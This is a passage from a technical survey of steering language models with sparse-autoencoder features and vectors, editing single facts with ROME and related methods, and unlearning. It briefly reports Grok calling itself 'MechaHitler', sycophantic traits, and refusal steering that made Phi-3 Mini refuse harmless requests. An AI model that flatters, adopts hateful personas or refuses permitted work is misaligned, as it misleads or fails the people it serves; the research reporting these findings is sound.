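$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

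ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $\mathbf{w}_i$, $b_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are also learned in training. Training minimises the average of this penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The reconstruction term on the left grows with the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity term penalizes every active feature, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation from small amounts of every feature, and no feature would have a specific meaning. The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ prevents the network from lowering the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every direction long.

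The largest of three autoencoders had about 34 million features, though roughly 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and those features together accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 pieces of text matched the proposed meaning of the bridge feature. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge and to sentences about it in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, so it covers forms of the target that a keyword filter would miss. They found it harder to measure how often a feature stays inactive when its concept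 is present, which is the most important error for someone trying to remove a subject.

### Adding a vector

Most steering methods add a list of numbers, or vector, to the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes the basic form as

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations at one layer and one token, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. The weights stay the same, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the model's original behaviour.

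The vector can be the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A cheaper method needs only two sets of contrasting examples, such as answers that mention goblins and answers to the same questions that don't. The developer runs both sets through the model and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

$P$ contains the examples with the concept, and $N$ contains those without it. The vector also includes any other difference between the sets. If the goblin answers are consistently more playful, subtracting the vector will also make the model more serious.

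Templeton and colleagues steered in a slightly different way, by clamping the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure. The software replaces the feature's strength with a fixed value $c$, rebuilds the activations, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the one feature cancels out, which leaves

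$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Suppose the feature's highest normal value is 5, so the clamp is 50. The software adds 45 times the direction on a token about the bridge, where the feature is already at 5, and 50 times the direction on a token about a pelican, where the feature is at 0. The clamp therefore changes unrelated text slightly more than text about the bridge.

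The Golden Gate Bridge feature was specific because it stayed off in most contexts. Clamping it turned it on in all of them, so it affected the model's answers indiscriminately. Anthropic called the demonstration a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That is a fair description of the intervention, which changed one feature out of millions, but not of its effect on the answers.

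### Anthropic's test of 29 features

A developer needs to know whether steering weaker than Golden Gate Claude's can change one behaviour without affecting others. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined this, again in Claude 3 Sonnet, using 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured general knowledge with MMLU, which the Antislop tests also used, and medical knowledge with PubMedQA.

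The useful steering range for all 29 features was −5 to 5. Knowledge scores stayed fairly steady within that range but fell sharply outside it, in some cases until the model was unusable.

Side effects appeared even within that range. Raising a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also increased its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration raised it by only 3.9%. No one could have predicted either side effect from the texts that activate the feature. Anthropic's explanation is that researchers choose a feature based on the contexts that activate it, which doesn't guarantee that strengthening it will have a matching effect on the output.

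Some results were better. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without lowering accuracy on the bias test. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so small differences may be noise. In a preliminary experiment on abortion and immigration, they found ordinary prompts about as well targeted as steering.

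### AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, made that comparison on a much larger scale. It draws 500 concepts for each setting from the features of sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Each method has to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with it. A language model then rates every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

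$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that only partly addressed the question would get ratings of 2, 1 and 2 and an overall score of 1.5. One that ignored the question would score 0, because a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) collects the scores for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The last two methods in the table appeared after the benchmark.

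| Method | How it works | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction written by another model | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains the weights | 0.714 | Not reported |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns a steering vector by training | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts averages of contrasting examples | 0.178 | 0.322 |
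| Sparse autoencoder | Strengthens one feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| RePS, single vector | Learns a vector from preferences between answers | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | Uses a second network to generate a vector from a description | 0.742 | 1.091 |

Prompting beat every original method, and the sparse autoencoder came last even though the concepts came from its own features. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) notes that no earlier method had consistently surpassed prompting on AxBench. HyperSteer's scores are higher on both models, but only by 0.011 and 0.016.

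Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. A label describes the text that activates a feature, and a language model often writes it. Jørgensen and Hansen labeled features by matching them to tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. The features then scored close to LoRA on several subjects.

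Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, probably because they were simpler. LoRA's score came from the original, harder labels, so the near tie somewhat overstates how well steering did against it. The gap in the concept rating alone mostly closed, which suggests poor labels were a large part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and expect prompting to remain more useful in products.

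AxBench has other weaknesses. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that AxBench's concepts are often very narrow and that its instructions were not designed to test them. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some answers that clearly contained the concept. The main limitation for removal is that the scores in the table reward adding a concept.

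### Steering only where it is needed

Golden Gate Claude would have been less disruptive if the software had strengthened the feature only in conversations about travel. Conditional steering works this way. It multiplies the steering vector by a gate $g$, which depends on the activations:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v$$

In the simplest version, $g$ is 1 when the activations match a condition and 0 otherwise. In its 2024 study, Anthropic proposed changing one feature only while another is active. Researchers have since steered a model towards refusal only when a condition is met. A developer could, for example, push the model towards refusing when its activations resemble those for questions about weapons, and leave other conversations alone. The gate is then a classifier, much like the probe that Anthropic uses to flag conversations, and it also produces false positives and false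 negatives.

Heyman and Vandeputte developed a gate that opens by degrees. They first measured how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations, by running the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and subtracting. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method learns a vector $z$ and a gate that together imitate the effect of the prompt:

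$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

When $w \cdot h + b$ is negative, the gate is closed and the activations don't change. A-PSR, the version that steers at every layer, scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. It scored higher because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, though on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the question.

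Steering can also supplement an instruction. In tests of formatting instructions, the larger Gemma model followed them 85.7% of the time with a prompt alone. Adding the single-layer version of the method raised this to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. The smaller model improved more, from 66.8% to 83.2%, but its coherence fell from 88.6 to 84.5.

### Counting the side effects

AxBench's three ratings do not measure whether steering makes a model worse at mathematics or more biased. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the same two sizes of Gemma 2, using 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. It also tests each adjustable method at different strengths.

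Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. A-PSR raised the larger model's concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, but its average loss on eleven other measures was 12% of each measure's range. Side effects generally grew with strength. Methods that learn their vectors by training did better than those that take them from averages or from a sparse autoencoder, perhaps because training penalises vectors that spoil the answers.

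Results for the smaller model show how the side effects of steering change in other languages. Yang and colleagues built the interventions from English examples, then tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows differences from the unsteered model, in points on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
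|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The concept carried over well to the other languages with these four methods, an advantage over a list of English words. But difference in means reduced relevance more than twice as much in those languages as in English, so a developer who tested only in English would underestimate the loss.

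A-PSR's gate evidently did not confine the side effects, possibly because it learned from a prompt that requests the concept in every answer. Such training would have done little to teach the gate to stay closed on unrelated questions. The comparison covers only two small models from 2024, and it weights all eleven side effects equally, so a developer who cares about only one of them could rank the methods differently.

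### Persona vectors

Researchers have tried steering character traits as well as topics. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) was prompted by cases such as xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. Anthropic focused on evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and hallucination (making things up).

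Heyman and Vandeputte, who reused the method, describe its steps. For each trait, a language model writes five instructions that encourage it, five that discourage it, and 20 questions for training. The target model answers every question ten times under every instruction, which gives 1,000 answers for each set of instructions. Another model checks whether the answers show the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that a developer can use the vector to monitor how strongly a trait is present, or use it with a negative $\alpha$ to suppress a trait that a model picked up in fine-tuning.

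A single vector of this kind gives fairly weak control. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted its strength until the model's answers were as coherent as those under prompting, then scored how clearly those answers showed the trait. On three models, the vector scored between 28.9 and 34.8 out of 100, while prompting scored between 71.6 and 95.7. A-PSR beat prompting by about one point on two of the models and by 12 points on the third. These tests measured how well each method could produce a trait, so they are only indirect evidence about suppressing one.

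Anthropic also used persona vectors to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. It steered the model towards the trait during training, a method the company compares to a vaccine. Training on examples full of flattery, for instance, normally shifts the weights towards flattery. If the steering vector already supplies the flattery, the model can fit the examples with less change to its weights. Removing the vector after training then removes the flattery too.

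The technique maintained good behaviour when the model trained on data that would otherwise have taught it the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU. Unlike ordinary steering, it changes the weights the model learns, so developers don't have to keep applying a vector after training. But they have to know which trait to expect. OpenAI could have tried it against excessive whimsy in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data if it had found the goblins in time.

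### Suppressing a subject

Removing a subject would mean steering away from it with a negative strength. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, designed the RePS method to both add and suppress concepts. At suppression, it matched vectors from standard training on Gemma 2 and outperformed them on the larger Gemma 3 models. It also kept working under jailbreak prompts that defeated an instruction not to mention the concept. This is an important advantage over prompting, because a user can write prompts that override an instruction but cannot directly change the model's activations.

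Templeton and colleagues found a single feature that responds to many kinds of error in computer code. They gave the model a short program that fails because of a misspelt variable name, and the model normally predicted an error message. When they suppressed the feature by clamping it to a large negative value, the model instead predicted the answer that the program would have given without the mistake. Suppressing a feature for a dangerous chemical might similarly produce confident wrong answers instead of refusals, which could be hazardous if someone asked how to store the chemical safely.

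Jørgensen and Hansen cite several attempts to remove knowledge with sparse autoencoders. A hazardous subject is harder to target than a bug or a bridge because it consists of many concepts, and a developer would need to find a feature for each. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete. They also found that rarer concepts need larger autoencoders, so an obscure laboratory technique may have no feature even when ordinary chemistry has thousands.

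Clamping also misses any knowledge in the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, because the procedure adds that part back unchanged. For Claude 3 Sonnet, this remainder was up to 35% of the variance. Leaving it out would remove a good deal of unrelated information too. A fair test would therefore need questions about the hazardous subject, such as those in the WMDP benchmark, and questions about closely related harmless science.

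The side effects can be considerable even when the aim is only to make a model more cautious. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes experiments that strengthened refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The steered model refused more harmless requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question in those tests, so refusals do not explain the lower scores. A weaker clamp reduces the damage but makes the model less likely to refuse the requests the developer wanted to stop.

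## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome: editing a single fact

Steering lasts only as long as the software keeps altering the activations. To correct a single fact permanently, a developer can edit the weights. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). A popular demonstration changes the Eiffel Tower's location in the model from Paris to Rome. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on LessWrong, the edited model wrote that the tower "is right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". The edit mentioned only the city, so the model had combined the new location with other information about Rome.

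### Causal tracing

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward module then processes each token separately. To find out which parts matter when a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the same prompt three times, a procedure they call causal tracing:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the software saves all the activations.
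2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the software adds the same noise but puts back the saved activations at one token and one layer.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the restoration run, the restored activations carried information about the answer. The size of the effect is

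$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one layer's activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points. Feed-forward modules accounted for up to 6.6 points at that token, and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention then carries the information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the answer.

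### Changing what a layer retrieves

A feed-forward module contains two matrices. The first helps turn a token's activations into a list of numbers called a key, $k$, which identifies the subject. The second, $W$, multiplies the key to produce another list, the value $v$, which holds facts about the subject. ROME changes $W$ so that the key for the Eiffel Tower produces a value that leads to "Rome":

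$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$W'$ is the edited matrix. $k_*$ is the tower's key, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with its name. $v_*$ is the new value, which the software finds by trying values in place of the module's output until the model predicts "Rome", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". $C$ is $KK^\top$, where $K$ contains keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which directions the keys of other subjects lie in. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. $\Lambda$ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that $W'k_*$ equals $v_*$ exactly.

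Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that the first number in a value stands for Paris and the second for Rome. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, $Wk_*$ is (5, 0), which means Paris. The difference from the new value is (−5, 5). $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), and multiplying it by $k_*$ gives 1.25, so $\Lambda$ is (−4, 4). The edited matrix is

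$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

$W'k_*$ is (0, 5), so the model now places the tower in Rome. If the Louvre has the key (1, 0), its value changes from (3, 0) to (2, 1), which still mostly means Paris. Without $C$ in the formula, its value would have become (0.5, 2.5), which mostly means Rome. However, $C$ can't protect every subject. The value for a subject with the key (0, 1) changes from (2, 0) to (−2, 4), so the model places that subject in Rome too.

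ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers. It can insert up to 10,000 facts at once, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

### The first tests

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign a low probability. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also tested paraphrases, which should get the new answer, and similar subjects, which should keep their original answers. The table shows the percentage of tests that GPT-2 XL passed on 7,500 of the statements.

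| Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, which uses another network to calculate the edit | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only one of these methods to do well on all three tests. However, a model passes the first test if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if those probabilities are 2% and 1% and it would probably say neither. Fifteen volunteers read generated text and found that ROME's was more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

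Two limitations were already clear in 2022. ROME's edits work in one direction, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Edited models also make up supporting details. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

### Ripple effects

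If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy, and the nearest river is no longer the Seine. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models' answers reflect such consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains six kinds of test and several thousand edits, one of which gives the singer Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

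| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Is Prince now Nicholas's sibling? |
| Facts about the new answer | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? |
| Other names | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? |
| Other correct answers | Is Tyka Nelson still his sibling? |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Is his mother still the same person? |

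The tests covered only edits that had worked and questions whose original answers the model had known. Even so, average scores for ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model. The edited models nearly always handled other names for the subject well. But GPT-2 edited with ROME got only 26.5% of the logical consequences right, and only 37.6% of the unrelated facts about the subject. The damage to unrelated facts is particularly worrying because CounterFact, which checks similar subjects, would miss it.

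After edits with ROME, GPT-J got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit to a popular subject affects more facts.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that began "Imagine that", did better than ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 on LLaMA. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts that follow from it. If the new fact is false, someone still has to decide what follows, such as whether a tower in Rome should still have been built for the Paris exhibition of 1889. The consequences of a true correction are easier to determine, because a developer can look them up.

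### Tracing does not show where to edit

Causal tracing helped ROME's designers choose which layer to edit, on the reasonable assumption that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually make their edits. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and compared the results with the tracing effect at the same layer.

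The success of an edit was essentially unrelated to the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. In variants of the task, including erasing a fact, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2%.

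Causal tracing still shows where information about a fact passes through the model, but an edit elsewhere may override that information. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, and on average the middle layers do well in both tracing and editing. To edit an individual fact, a developer would do better to use a layer that usually works than to trace the fact first.

### Answers in ordinary use

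Many editing tests use a shortcut called teacher forcing. The model predicts the expected answer one token at a time, and after each prediction the software supplies the correct token, even if the model got it wrong. A model that gets the first word wrong can therefore still score well on the rest. The software also stops the model at the length of the correct answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from existing quizzes, and used six editing methods to correct answers that models had got wrong. Under the usual test, edits succeeded about 96% of the time. When Llama 2 7B had to answer normally, the average success rate was 38.5%. ROME's rate was 58.5%, slightly below the 61.1% for a simple form of fine-tuning.

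They then changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and ROME edits to Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Answers counted as correct |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, scored by matching tokens | 98.5% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 96.7% |
| Another model judges the answer | 95.4% |
| The model decides when to stop | 47.8% |
| The prompt also includes instructions | 55.6% |

Most of the drop came from letting the model finish its own answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then repeated his name over and over. Others added false or irrelevant statements. False statements are worse than repetition because they could give someone new grounds for complaint even after the original fact has been corrected.

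*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) used a different strict test, in which the model had to write the new answer and avoid the old one within 50 tokens. After 1,000 edits, MEND's success rate was 1.8%, compared with 51.5% when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. The success rate of IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, fell from 68.8% on the looser test to 0.4% on the strict one. IKE's low score is hard to reconcile with the good results for prompts in RippleEdits, though Cohen and colleagues had left out edits that failed. Some newer work, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), uses normal generation as a main measure of success.

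### Damage from many edits

A company that corrected facts on request would have to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports the effects of making up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. At first nearly every new edit worked, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and facts about similar subjects. Somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier edits, stop accepting new ones and fail at basic language tasks. These disabling edits left the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did.

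Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME, but still only 0.1% of answers were right after 1,000 edits. The average for all six methods was 9.3%. Fine-tuning retained the most edits, at 40.5%, but it destroyed most of the unrelated knowledge they tested.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent the damage by restricting where an edit can go. If $K_0$ contains the keys of facts to preserve and $\Delta$ is the proposed change, AlphaEdit multiplies $\Delta$ by a matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. The preserved facts then keep their values:

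$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the two-number example, if only the Louvre needs protection, AlphaEdit can put the whole change in the second column of $W$:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The tower still moves to Rome, and the Louvre's value stays at exactly (3, 0). Values for subjects missing from $K_0$ may change. In AlphaEdit's tests on Llama 3, 98.9% of new facts and 94.2% of paraphrases succeeded. But the score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after.

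A real model stores far more facts than a sample can include. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that $P$ is therefore only approximate, and small errors add up over successive edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) adds that the space left for edits is finite and that AlphaEdit calculates it only once.

Papers on newer methods report much longer runs of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests its method, StableEdit, on up to 2 million edits, and finds that several older methods score close to zero on Mistral 7B in runs of about 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and gives examples of edits that still work after 20,000 changes to Llama 3 8B. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a procedure that, after each edit, gives the model the same weights as making all the edits so far at once. This removes the damage caused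 by editing in sequence, but not any weakness in making the edits together.

These numbers depend heavily on the test. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured whether edited models could use new facts while following instructions. Its method, RoSE, scored 67.3% on Llama 3.1 8B for sequences of up to 20 edits, but only 59.2% at 40. A method that still works after a million edits in one test may therefore be unreliable in conversation.

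### Replacing a fact and deleting it

ROME replaces one answer with another, but someone who asks for a fact to be deleted wants the model to have no answer. Making "Paris" unlikely only causes the model to produce another word, as banning a token does, and a wrong city would be a new error.

The old fact can also survive the edit. Since edits work in one direction, a model that places the tower in Rome may still name it when asked for a famous landmark in Paris. Indirect questions sometimes bring back the old answer too. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 RippleEdits questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits and found that it had given the original answer in 20.5% of cases. These questions were about consequences of the edit, so they don't directly test whether a deleted fact can be recovered. Someone with the weights could search more thoroughly for the old fact by reading the activations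 in other layers or running a relearning test. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) criticises the usual tests for checking only the model's output and not whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, adapted editing for unlearning. Their method redirects the key of an unwanted fact to a neutral value, such as one that makes the model end its answer. It also requires the layer's new output to have nothing in common with the old value. The edited matrix is

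$$W' = P\tilde{D}W, \qquad P = I - VV^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions of the old values, $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, and $P$ removes those directions from the output. $\tilde{D}$ is chosen to produce the neutral value while changing other facts as little as possible.

Unlike AlphaEdit's $P$, which acts on keys, this projection acts on the layer's output, so it affects every subject. In the two-number example, removing the tower's old value would set the Paris number to zero for the Louvre too. A real layer has thousands of directions, and 50 facts use at most 50 of them, so much less is lost. But the projection could still damage facts with similar answers.

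The table shows results for Qwen3 4B after unlearning 50 facts. Lower scores are better for the forgotten facts and paraphrases, while higher scores are better for similar subjects. The last column comes from a separate set of questions the model should forget.

| Method | Forgotten facts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Forgotten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.4 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 30.6 |
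| Gradient ascent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| MEMIT | 0.8 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 29.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 25.4 |

Gradient ascent scored well on forgetting because it ruined the model's ability to write. ZeroUnlearn avoided this damage and, by this measure, completely removed the facts in the first column, but it did only slightly better than AlphaEdit. It lost about a quarter of the original score on similar subjects and kept most of it on the separate questions. Results were also modest on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, where Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 39.7 to 35.7 on the easiest level.

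Lin and colleagues show that the edited layer's outputs for the forgotten facts moved well away from the originals, but this is weak evidence that the model as a whole has lost the facts, because the method forces that layer to change. They report no relearning test. Their choice of layers fits Hase and colleagues' finding. In the Llama models, tracing at the subject's last token pointed to early layers, but editing those damaged the model's general abilities, so Lin and colleagues edited middle layers instead.

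### Correcting a date of birth

The complaint about Max Schrems's date of birth calls for replacing a single fact, so the tests of single edits matter more here than the failures after hundreds of edits. RippleEdits includes dates of birth, but Meng and colleagues did not study numerical knowledge. Most of these experiments used models with 20 billion weights or fewer, so they are only a rough guide to how edits would work in ChatGPT.

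Before editing, OpenAI would have to confirm that the wrong date is a stable association, the same check that the Holmen case called for. After editing, it would need to test at least the following:

- **Different forms of request.** The model should give the right date in a full biography as well as in reply to a direct question. Gupta and colleagues found that after successful edits in question form, GPT models failed to complete the matching sentence about 70% of the time.
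- **Consequences.** His age should match the new date, and so should answers about "the founder of noyb". The old date should not return when someone asks who was born on that day.
- **Other facts about him.** His career, nationality and legal cases should stay the same. The RippleEdits results suggest that this is a serious risk.
- **Other people.** Campaigners with similar biographies, and people born on the old date, should keep their own birthdays.

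The calculation is quick. ZeroUnlearn, for example, took about two and a half minutes to process ten facts in a model with 3 billion weights. Most of the work would be in testing, and OpenAI would have to repeat those tests after later edits and check again whenever it released a new model. To correct a single date, it would be simpler to put the right one in the prompt whenever his name comes up. That would not affect other facts about him, although the wrong date would remain in the weights.

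## Making a model forget Harry Potter

Knowledge editing suits a target that fits in one sentence. A series of novels contains thousands of connected facts, so making a model forget one requires a method that works on whole books. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter series. They released the resulting model and invited others to look for anything it still remembered.

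### Retraining as the standard

By the strict standard for removal, the unlearned Llama 2 should closely match a model trained from scratch without the novels. Such a model could still answer some questions about Harry Potter, because its training data would include reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles. It could probably identify Hogwarts as a fictional school, but it might give a made-up answer about a detail that appears only in the novels. Yoon and colleagues accept both outcomes, since only the influence of the novels themselves must be removed.

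Retraining usually takes too much computing time. Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain, or about 21 years on a single graphics processor, and a company might receive many removal requests. An early method to reduce this, SISA, divides the training data into parts and trains a separate small model on each. A removal request then requires retraining only the model that used the unwanted data. Lizzo and Heck report that SISA worked well for image classification but rarely suits language models, since it needs a special training process from the start and much more storage. Most researchers instead fine-tune the finished model to try to approximate the result of retraining.

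### Predicting what an ignorant model would write

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know what a model that had never been trained on the books would have predicted for each token in them. Making the actual next token less likely does not produce those predictions. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama 2 gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so training against "Ron" mostly promotes "Hermione". The model has to be trained toward a plausible alternative from outside the books.

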